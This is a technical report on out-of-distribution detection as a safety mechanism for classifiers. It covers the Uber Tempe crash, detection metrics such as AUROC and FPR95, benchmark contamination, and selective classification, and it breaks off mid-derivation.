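# Out-of-distribution detection as a safety mechanism: refusing unknown inputs without losing accuracy on known ones

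## What unknown inputs are and why a classifier must be able to refuse them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs to which a trained machine-learning model can give no correct answer, so that the system around the model can refuse them. Researchers study it mostly for classifiers. An image classifier learns from examples of a fixed list of classes, say dog, cat and horse, and then assigns one of those classes to every new image. If it is given a photograph of a bicycle, it still outputs dog, cat or horse. OOD detection computes a score for each input and compares it with a cut-off. Inputs that score above the cut-off get the classifier's ordinary answer, and the rest go to a person or some other fallback.

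How important it is to refuse unknown inputs depends on what the classifier is used for. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) mentions a food classifier that receives users' selfies, where a wrong label is a nuisance. It also says that a driving system should issue a warning and hand control to the driver when it meets an object absent from its training data.

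### Why softmax has no way to express "none of these"

The last layer of a classifying network produces one number per class, called a logit. A higher logit means stronger evidence for that class. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose that a photograph of a dog produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and horse. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, their sum is 11.11, and dividing by the sum gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now suppose that the bicycle produces −8, −9 and −10, which is very weak evidence for all three animals. The probabilities come out as 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 again. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so softmax keeps the differences between logits and throws away their overall level. And nothing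 guarantees that the bicycle's logits will be low in the first place. If it happens to produce 6, 1 and 0, the output is "dog" with a probability of 99%. (These numbers are made up, but Yang and colleagues describe overconfidence of this kind as the observation from which the field began.)

*Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) writes the softmax output as $p(C_i \mid x, x \in \mathcal{K})$, the probability of class $C_i$ given that the input $x$ belongs to the set $\mathcal{K}$ of known classes. This condition forces a choice among the known classes, and the probabilities sum to one because one of those classes is assumed to be right. With three classes, even a split of a third each does not mark the input as unknown, since a blurred image of an animal that could be any of the three would produce the same split.

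One fix is to add a fourth class, "none of these", but training it takes examples, and the things that are not dogs, cats or horses have no natural boundary to sample within. Yang and colleagues review methods that train on collected outliers and report that performance depends heavily on how those outliers relate to the unknown inputs that appear later. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) instead introduces OpenMax, a layer that adds an entry for "unknown", so the probabilities of the known classes no longer have to sum to one. When an input lies far from a class's training examples, OpenMax shifts part of that class's activation to the "unknown" entry.

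### Known and unknown inputs

An input is known, or in-distribution (ID), if its true class is on the model's list, and unknown, or OOD, if it is not. For the three-animal classifier, every dog is known and every bicycle is unknown, regardless of the quality of the photograph. When a known class looks different from the training data, this is a case of covariate shift. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ while the relation of labels to inputs $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. It occurs when a camera starts to blur or when a vision model trained on daytime images is run at night.

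The distinction matters because the two cases need different remedies. A blurry photo of a dog still has a correct label on the list, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) expect the classifier to find it in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors. When the input belongs to a new class, such as a bicycle, the model has "no hope of reaching a correct label", as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) puts it. Better generalisation helps with the dog, but *SeNeDiF-OOD* (2026) argues that the bicycle requires an explicit mechanism for rejection.

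Not everybody draws the line there. Yang and colleagues concede that in high-risk uses such as medical image classification, a developer may want the model to refuse anything that departs from the training data, including known classes with an unfamiliar appearance. Engineers who certify autonomous systems also tend to use the wider sense. Hodge and colleagues start from the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which a developer claims that a system is safe, and compare it with what the model has learned. For a traffic-sign detector built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign with only a handful of training images is inside it but may still be outside what the model has learned. Hodge and colleagues want a monitor to catch both, even though the rare sign may well be on the class list.

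Unknown inputs are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the known ones and far-OOD if they do not. When the known data are CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues count images of other objects, such as apples and bottles, as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, surface textures and scenery as far-OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) describes near-OOD data as differing from the known data only in class, and far-OOD data as also differing in general appearance, which makes them easier to spot. For ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clean division by meaning and grouped the unknown datasets by how badly detectors did on them. On that benchmark, "near" therefore means "hard to detect" by definition, so it cannot explain why those inputs are hard to detect.

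To refuse anything, a system needs a detection score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the classifier's label}, & S(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{refusal}, & S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

In this report, a higher score means that an input is more like the known data; some publications, including *OpenOOD v1.5*, reverse the scale. Many scores use the embedding, the vector that represents an input before the network's final layer. Two photographs of dogs can differ in nearly every pixel and still have embeddings that are close together, which is why Bendale and Boult argued for measuring distance from the known data using the network's features rather than pixels.

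### Neighbouring problems

Several fields study unfamiliar inputs under different names. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one group, without asking the model to tell classes apart. It may look only for covariate shift, as in industrial inspection, where a part with a surface defect is an anomaly even though it is still the same kind of part. According to Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the training data for anomaly detection may already contain some anomalies. An anomaly can even be a rare member of the training distribution.

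Open-set recognition is much closer to OOD detection. The model has to label known inputs correctly and detect unknown ones. Researchers test it by withholding classes from a single dataset, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and treating the other four as unknown. Yang and colleagues argue that OOD detection is the same problem when the classifier has several classes, and that the two fields differ mostly in how they test and train. OOD researchers usually take their unknown inputs from other datasets. They also allow training on collected outliers, which open-set researchers avoid because they want a theoretical bound on the risk. According to the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), the name OOD detection dates from a 2017 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel, but the field developed from earlier work on novelty detection and open-set recognition.

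### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at a place without a crossing. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's data to reconstruct how the perception software handled her.

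The software had three classes for the objects it detected, namely vehicle, pedestrian and bicyclist, and a further label, "other", for unknown objects. These are the labels it gave to the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along the next lane or stationary |
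| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so although she was walking steadily, it treated her several times as a new object standing still. The label "other" made this worse, because the software gave such objects no goal, assumed they would stay where they were, and ignored them as possible obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path.

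The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. The operator got no alert during that second. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and she took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

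The crash is only partly an example of an unknown input. The classifier had a "pedestrian" class, so by the definition above the woman was a known input with a wrong label. A person beside a bicycle, at night and away from a crossing, is closer to covariate shift than to a new class, though the NTSB does not analyse the crash in those terms. The NTSB points to a design that did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Much of what went wrong, such as the lost tracking history, was not a classification problem. The NTSB's timeline lists labels and predicted paths but no confidence scores, so we cannot tell from it whether a detection score would have singled her out. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

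The case does fit in how the car responded to the label "other". The software gave the object this label several times, meaning that it matched none of the software's classes. This in effect refused the input, and the car drove less cautiously as a result.

### What a refusal buys

A refusal is useful only because of the action it triggers, such as handing over to a person, stopping safely, or switching to a second system that works differently. Hodge and colleagues therefore pair run-time monitoring with a strategy that specifies the immediate response to each alert.

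In Tempe, all of these were possible, but none was working. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering. Uber's software was not designed to brake hard when braking could only soften a collision, not prevent it. Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking at the factory, but that system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulations made the generous assumption that the sensors worked ideally.

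After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking active, removed the one-second delay and retained an object's earlier positions when its label changed. These changes affect what the car does when a label is doubtful. In Uber's own simulation, later software prevented the crash, but it also classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, so the simulation doesn't show what the better fallbacks would have achieved alone. If a system has no fallback, refusing an input leaves it without an answer and doesn't change what happens next.

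### Two trade-offs

Anyone who sets a threshold has to worry about false alarms, as Uber did. A false alarm is a known input that the system refuses, and a miss is an unknown input that it accepts. Suppose four known inputs have detection scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and four unknown ones have scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.45, the system accepts all the known inputs and one unknown one. Raising the threshold to 0.65 makes it refuse that unknown input, but also the known input at 0.5. No threshold gets all eight right, because one unknown input scores higher than one of the known ones. This is the threshold trade-off: with the model and the score fixed, refusing more unknown inputs means refusing more known ones.

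Counting only the unknown inputs that a detector wrongly accepts does not show whether it is useful. Zhang and colleagues define the formal aim of OOD detection as minimising "open space risk", the share of accepted data that is unknown. A detector that accepted a few very typical dog pictures and refused everything else could reduce this risk to zero, but it would be useless. For this sort of reason, they add that the objective of the underlying task must count as well.

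The training trade-off arises earlier, while the network's weights are still changing. Ordinary training teaches a classifier only to tell the known classes apart, and the features that separate dogs from cats may not help separate animals from bicycles. A developer can add a second objective, such as packing the embeddings of known inputs tightly together so that unknown inputs are more likely to fall outside. Because both objectives act on the same weights, adding the second can reduce accuracy on known inputs, though it doesn't always. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, adding a score to a finished network leaves accuracy on known inputs unchanged, while methods that alter the training raise it in some cases and lower it in others.

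Yang and colleagues state that OOD detection should not harm the classification of known inputs. Measuring accuracy before and after applying a training method shows whether the method meets this requirement. A threshold cannot meet it if the scores of known and unknown inputs overlap and the system refuses anything near the overlap, because known inputs that score below the threshold get no label. An operator can move a threshold back within minutes, but undoing a bad choice of training objective means retraining the network.

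## How detectors are measured: AUROC, FPR at 95% recall and benchmarks

False alarms and misses both depend on where an operator sets the threshold, so a single pair of error rates describes a detector at only one setting. To compare detectors, researchers run them on a test set that mixes known and unknown inputs and summarise how well the scores separate the two. The usual summaries are AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR, which can give very different impressions of the same detector.

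One made-up example can illustrate all of these metrics. Detection scores are normally distributed, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for known inputs, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for unknown inputs. Known inputs usually score higher, but the unknown scores are so spread out that a few exceed nearly every known score.

### The ROC curve and AUROC

Take known inputs as the positive class. At a threshold $\lambda$, the true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of known inputs that the detector accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unknown inputs that it accepts:

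$$\text{TPR}(\lambda) = P(S_{\text{known}} \ge \lambda), \qquad \text{FPR}(\lambda) = P(S_{\text{unknown}} \ge \lambda)$$

Lowering the threshold raises both rates. In the example they move like this:

| Threshold | Known inputs accepted (TPR) | Unknown inputs accepted (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 16% | 7% |
| 2 | 50% | 16% |
| 1 | 84% | 31% |
| 0.355 | 95% | 43% |
| 0 | 98% | 50% |
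| −1 | 99.9% | 69% |

Plotting TPR against FPR at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. An uninformative score produces a diagonal line, because it accepts known and unknown inputs at the same rate. A perfect score produces a curve through the top left corner, where the detector accepts all known inputs and no unknown ones.

AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one:

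$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR}\; d(\text{FPR}) = P(S_{\text{known}} > S_{\text{unknown}})$$

In the example, the difference between a known and an unknown score is normal, with mean 2 and variance $1 + 4 = 5$. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{5}) \approx 0.81$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Guessing would give 0.5. Many papers multiply AUROC by 100, so they would report this value as 81.

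AUROC covers every threshold, including those nobody would use, so detectors with the same AUROC can perform differently at the thresholds used in practice. A second detector whose known scores have mean 1.26 and whose unknown scores have mean 0, both with standard deviation 1, would also have an AUROC of 0.81. But when it accepts 95% of known inputs, it accepts 65% of unknown ones, against 43% for the detector in the table. AUROC also doesn't show how a detector behaves at high scores. The detector in the table accepts equal shares of known and unknown inputs at a threshold of 4, and a larger share of the unknown ones above it, so the inputs it scores highest are the least safe to accept. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the classifier labels the accepted inputs correctly.

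### FPR95 and the two meanings of "positive"

FPR95 measures the detector at one threshold, the one that accepts 95% of known inputs:

$$\text{FPR95} = \text{FPR}(\lambda_{95}), \qquad \text{where } \text{TPR}(\lambda_{95}) = 0.95$$

For a normal distribution, 95% of the values lie above the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations, so here $\lambda_{95} = 2 - 1.645 = 0.355$ and FPR95 is 43%. Lower is better. FPR95 is easier to interpret than AUROC, but it depends on an arbitrary choice of TPR. Some papers use 80% instead, according to *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023). In the example, this would lower the FPR to 28% without changing the detector.

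AUROC and FPR95 can also rank two detectors in opposite orders. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, trained a network with their method CIDER on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They compared it with the simplest detection score, the classifier's highest softmax probability. On scenery photographs from the Places365 dataset, CIDER had a better FPR95 (79.6% against 84.4%) but a worse AUROC (73.4 against 74.2).

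A more serious problem is that researchers disagree about which class is positive. If unknown inputs are positive, "95% TPR" means that the detector catches 95% of *unknown* inputs, and the FPR is the share of known inputs it refuses. In the example, refusing every input that scores below 3.29 catches 95% of unknown inputs but also refuses about 90% of known ones. The detector's "FPR at 95% TPR" is therefore 43% if known inputs are positive and about 90% if unknown inputs are. For the second detector, whose known and unknown scores have equal spreads, the figure is 65% either way, so the effect of the choice depends on how the scores are distributed.

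Ming and colleagues count known inputs as positive, as did the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Zhang and colleagues count unknown inputs as positive in *OpenOOD v1.5*, as do Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). *Beyond AUROC & co.* lists papers that use each convention and warns that figures with the same name may not be the same measure.

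Everyday terms such as "false alarm" are also unreliable. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines FPR95 with known inputs as positive, then describes it as a measure of "false alarms". Under that definition, FPR95 measures how often a detector accepts unknown inputs, which this report calls misses.

Readers comparing FPR95 figures from two papers have to check which class each paper treats as positive. AUROC stays the same if the classes are swapped and the score is reversed. Treating known inputs as the positive class is more practical, because a developer can then find the threshold that accepts 95% of them using known data alone. Finding the threshold that catches 95% of unknown inputs requires a representative sample of inputs the system has never encountered.

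### When unknown inputs are rare

Suppose that a system with the example detector receives 10,000 inputs, 1% of which are unknown. At the threshold of 0.355, the outcome is:

| | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 known inputs | 495 | 9,405 |
| 100 unknown inputs | 57 | 43 |

The detector raises 552 alarms, of which about one in ten is for an unknown input, and it misses 43 unknown inputs. Moving the threshold to 3.29 catches 95 of the 100 unknown inputs, but the detector then refuses about 8,900 known ones. Roughly one alarm in 95 is then correct, which is only slightly better than picking inputs at random.

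Accuracy doesn't help here, because a system that refuses nothing makes the right decision on 99% of these inputs, while the detector at a threshold of 0.355 does so on only 94.6%. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) avoids this by giving the two error rates equal weight, however many inputs of each kind there are. Its "detection error" is the lowest average of the two rates that any threshold achieves. In the example it is 23%, at a threshold of about 0.76. This makes detectors comparable, but equal weights would suit an operator only if unknown inputs were as common as known ones, or if missing an unknown input were proportionally worse than refusing a known one.

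Neither AUROC nor FPR95 changes when unknown inputs become rarer, because both use rates calculated separately for known and unknown inputs. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) counts this as an advantage of AUROC, while *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) considers AUROC less than ideal when one group is much larger than the other. Being unaffected by the proportion of unknown inputs helps when comparing results across test sets of different sizes, but an operator who has to staff a review desk needs to know how many alarms will be right, which AUROC doesn't measure.

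AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, does take the proportions into account. With TP, FP and FN as the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{AUPR} = \int_0^1 \text{precision}\; d(\text{recall})$$

AUPR-Out treats unknown inputs as positive, so precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of unknown inputs that the detector catches. AUPR-In treats known inputs as positive. In the example, AUPR-Out is about 0.86 when the test set contains equal numbers of each kind and about 0.39 when 1% of inputs are unknown. AUPR-In at 1% is above 0.99, but a random score would also get 0.99 because 99% of the inputs are known.

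An AUPR figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which class is positive and how common it is in the test set. Hendrycks and colleagues report that they treat unknown inputs as positive and use one for every five known inputs. At that ratio, about 70% of the example detector's alarms at 0.355 would be right, compared with 10% when one input in a hundred is unknown. Like AUROC, AUPR averages over thresholds, so it does not describe performance at any one of them. An operator choosing a threshold needs the two error rates at that threshold and an estimate of how common unknown inputs will be.

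### How a benchmark is built

All these measures depend on which unknown inputs the test contains, and for years researchers chose their own for each paper. Zhang and colleagues charted the test data of more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern. Yang and Wang's team had already complained that some authors reported only the datasets on which their method did well. They also complained that scores on some benchmarks had passed 99%, which left nothing useful to measure.

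OpenOOD, a shared code library with fixed test sets, was the response. Each of its benchmarks starts from a dataset of known images, on which the classifier trains, and adds several collections of unknown images. Two of the benchmarks in *OpenOOD v1.5* have the following parts:

| | CIFAR-10 benchmark | ImageNet-1K benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Known images for testing | 9,000 | 45,000 |
| Known images for tuning | 1,000 | 5,000 |
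| Near-OOD test sets | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO |
| Far-OOD test sets | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| Unknown images for tuning | 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |

The images for tuning are needed because many detectors have adjustable settings, such as how many neighbouring training images to compare an input with. In several earlier papers, researchers chose these settings using the same unknown images they tested on, which made the results too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues therefore set aside other unknown images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) uses no unknown images for tuning and instead withholds part of the known data to stand in for them. For ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large values inside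 the network, the average AUROC on the ImageNet-1K test sets stayed between 86.1 and 86.7 regardless of how much data was withheld.

Some detectors also train on collected outliers, which must not share classes with the test outliers either. In the first version of OpenOOD, the two sets did share classes. Zhang and colleagues say this overlap turned the task into ordinary supervised classification, because the network had already been trained on labelled examples of the classes it was supposed to detect as unfamiliar.

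A test can also be easy for reasons unrelated to the classes. Zhang and colleagues excluded two popular sets of resized images because the resizing had left visible artefacts, which a detector could spot while ignoring the content. For the same reason, each near-OOD group includes a dataset from the same source as the known images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for instance, both come from the larger Tiny Images collection and differ in their classes but hardly in style.

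A benchmark's unknown images must also contain nothing from the known classes. For the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they showed things from those classes. This filtering is manageable with ten known classes but harder with ImageNet-1K, whose thousand classes cover much of what people photograph.

### Known objects in the "unknown" test sets

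Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, took 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly used with ImageNet-1K and looked for objects from the thousand known classes. These are the shares of images in which they found one, leaving out unclear cases:

| Test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
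| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is in the class names. For example, Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". The rest comes from objects that the label doesn't name. Images in the "striped" class of Textures often show a zebra, and a picture labelled "sky" may contain an aeroplane. Comparing class names catches only the first kind of overlap.

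Mislabeled inputs can change both measures substantially. Suppose that 41.6% of the "unknown" inputs in the running example are really known and score like ordinary known inputs. The detector correctly accepts 95% of them, but the benchmark counts each acceptance as an error. FPR95 rises from 43% to about 65%, and AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.68. Even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 40%.

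These errors can also penalise stronger detectors more than weaker ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a photograph of a flying fox, an unknown class, with oranges, a known class, in the background. A strong vision transformer recognised the oranges confidently enough to accept the image, which counted as a mistake. The older, weaker ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that it refused the image, which counted as correct. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, results improved for both detectors they examined, and more for the stronger one. On Species, the gain was 25.6% for the maximum softmax probability and 33.2% for Mahalanobis distance, a score based on how far an embedding lies from the known classes. More than 85% of one strong detector's supposed errors on that dataset were images containing a known object.

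To replace the faulty sets, they built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 unknown classes. They first chose classes, using dictionary definitions, biological taxonomy and Wikipedia to rule out any that could fall under a known label. They excluded photographs of the Sumatran orangutan because one of the keywords for the known class is "orangutan", even though the Latin name given with it refers to the Bornean species. They could keep the northern elephant seal because it does not belong to the known class "sea lion".

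They then inspected every image themselves instead of hiring labellers. Nobody can remember a thousand classes, so the screen showed a classifier's five best guesses next to each image as a reminder. They discarded an image if a known object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the unknown object was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks. They believe nobody can automate this step, because a program that could filter out the hard cases would already solve the problem the benchmark poses.

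Clean classes also reveal failures that an average hides. The detector with the best mean FPR on NINCO still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it took for bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers publish results for each class along with the mean.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

*OpenOOD v1.5* compared about 40 methods in 2023. Every method with results on the ImageNet-1K benchmark had a higher AUROC on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. ASH, which deletes most of the activity in a late layer of the network and simplifies the rest, had the highest AUROC of the scores added to a standard ResNet-50, with 95.7 on the far-OOD sets and 78.2 on the near-OOD sets. Zhang and colleagues observed that progress on near-OOD had been slower, and suspected that researchers had designed their methods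 with far-OOD data in mind.

No method was best on every dataset. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, ASH had an AUROC of 75.3, while a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training embeddings had 90.6. On ImageNet-1K, ASH did better, with 78.2 against 71.1 for the nearest-neighbour detector.

This comparison led to the official leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), whose latest news item dates from June 2023. Researchers still rely on it. For example, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) takes some of its comparison figures from there. Readers who want recent results have to consult individual papers, in which researchers run the comparisons themselves and have an interest in the outcome.

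*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) has one of the fuller comparisons, using a small transformer network called Swin-T. The table lists the paper's FPR95 results alongside the contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues measured.

| ImageNet-1K test set | Known-class images | Maximum softmax probability | Vendi Novelty Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 41.6% | 80.9% | 70.0% |
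| NINCO (near) | removed by hand | 61.2% | 41.9% |
| Textures (far) | 25.6% | 60.9% | 42.9% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 4.9% | 49.3% | 25.7% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 2.5% | 37.3% | 15.2% |

Apart from NINCO, detectors appear to do worse on more contaminated test sets. Textures counts as far-OOD, yet its figures are almost the same as NINCO's. Five datasets are too few to prove that contamination is the cause, but it could explain much of the pattern. If 41.6% of the SSB-hard images are really known, and the detector accepts 95% of those, they contribute about 40 points of the 70% false positive rate. The rate on truly unknown images would then be about 52%, which is still poor. This estimate assumes that a known object has the same effect in the background as in the middle of the picture, which often won't be true. Because Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far by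 measured difficulty, some of the gap between the groups may come from labelling errors.

The comparison also confirms that no detector is best in every setting. The Vendi Novelty Score has the lowest average FPR95, at 39.2%, but other detectors beat it on iNaturalist and Textures. ASH, which led the 2023 results on ResNet-50, has an average AUROC of 45 on Swin-T, which is worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues had already found that ASH performs worse on transformers.

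Models that learn from images with captions do very well on some far-OOD data. Lu and colleagues list a CLIP-based detector called AdaNeg that accepts only 0.6% of iNaturalist images at 95% TPR. The advantage is much less clear on near-OOD data. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes another detector for such models. Its FPR95 on SSB-hard is 70.0%, level with the Vendi Novelty Score, but on NINCO it is 60.9%, compared with 41.9% for the Vendi Novelty Score. The underlying networks differ, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the scores.

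The hardest test so far uses images from ImageNet's own validation set. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds on a project that relabelled all 50,000 validation images and found none of the thousand ImageNet classes in 2,597 of them. Two annotators examined each of the 2,597 using reverse image search, a language model's description and a list of similar known classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They found that 962 images did show a known class and 980 were too ambiguous to use. The other 655 showed something identifiable outside the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". About 1.3% of the images in the "known" half of the standard benchmark were therefore unknown.

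On these 655 images, no combination of model and detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried had an FPR95 below 51%. Among classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet labels, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, from the very large network DINOv3-7B, and the lowest for ResNet-50 was 80.2%. EVA02-L, another strong classifier, had an FPR95 3.8 times as high on these images as on NINCO, even though Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of 21 detectors for each test set.

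The dataset is difficult partly because its images come from the same source as the known ones, so a detector cannot exploit differences in photographic style, as it might with NINCO. Another reason is that human labellers had once mistaken these images for a known class, and more than half show a close relative of that class, such as a different breed or a sister species. But a deployed system would meet a broader mix of unknown inputs, most of them presumably easier. The dataset is also small. With 655 images, a rate near 64% has a standard error of about two percentage points, and for DINOv3-7B the best detector led the second best by only 2.8 points.

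## The best rejection rule when known inputs can also be misclassified

AUROC and FPR95 count every refusal of a known input as a mistake, even when the classifier would have misclassified it, so that refusing it prevents an error. How much harm a threshold does therefore depends on which known inputs score below it.

Take a classifier that labels 76% of known inputs correctly, with a threshold that refuses 5% of them. If it answered all of 1,000 known inputs, it would get 760 right and 240 wrong. It now refuses 50, and the result depends on where those refusals fall:

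| The 50 refusals fall on | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| errors only | 760 | 190 | 80% |
| known inputs at random | 722 | 228 | 76% |
| correct answers only | 710 | 240 | 75% |

With random refusals, the system still answers 72% of all known inputs correctly, and its accuracy on accepted inputs stays at 76%. If it refuses only inputs it would misclassify, it loses no correct answers and its accuracy on accepted inputs rises to 80%. Coverage, the share of known inputs that the system accepts, is 95% in all three cases, so they can't be told apart by coverage alone.

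### Three problems and their objectives

Selective classification means refusing known inputs that the classifier would probably get wrong. Researchers long studied it separately from OOD detection. Xia and Bouganis (2022) combined the two in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, and named the combined problem selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data (SCOD). A SCOD system should refuse both unknown inputs and known inputs that it would misclassify.

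*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) expresses all three problems as minimising a quantity subject to a budget $b$ that limits refusals. $P_{\text{in}}$ is a probability over known inputs, $P_{\text{out}}$ over unknown inputs, and $P_{\text{test}}$ over the mixture the system receives in use.

| Problem | Minimise | Subject to |
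|---|---|---|
| Selective classification | $P_{\text{in}}(\text{accepted and misclassified})$ | $P_{\text{in}}(\text{refused}) \le b$ |
| OOD detection | $P_{\text{out}}(\text{accepted})$ | $P_{\text{in}}(\text{refused}) \le b$ |
| SCOD | $(1-c)\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{accepted and misclassified}) + c\,P_{\text{out}}(\text{accepted})$ | $P_{\text{test}}(\text{refused}) \le b$ |

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how much accepting an unknown input matters compared with misclassifying a known one. The OOD detection objective doesn't depend on the classifier's labels, so a detector can do very well on it while accepting every known input that the classifier gets wrong.

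### Deriving the joint rule

To find the best rule for SCOD, Narasimhan and colleagues replace the budget with a price for refusing known inputs. The total cost becomes

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{accepted and misclassified}) + c_{\text{in}}\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{refused}) + c_{\text{out}}\,P_{\text{out}}(\text{accepted})$$

Here $c_{\text{in}}$ is the penalty for refusing a known input, $c_{\text{out}}$ is the penalty for accepting an unknown one, and $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$ is the penalty for giving a known input the wrong label. These penalties depend on the budget and on how common unknown inputs are.

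The total cost is a sum over all possible inputs, so the system can minimise it by choosing the cheaper action for each input separately. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of known and unknown inputs at $x$, which measure how often inputs like $x$ occur in each group. Accepting $x$ and giving it the label $y$ contributes

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,\bigl(1 - P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\bigr) + c_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$$

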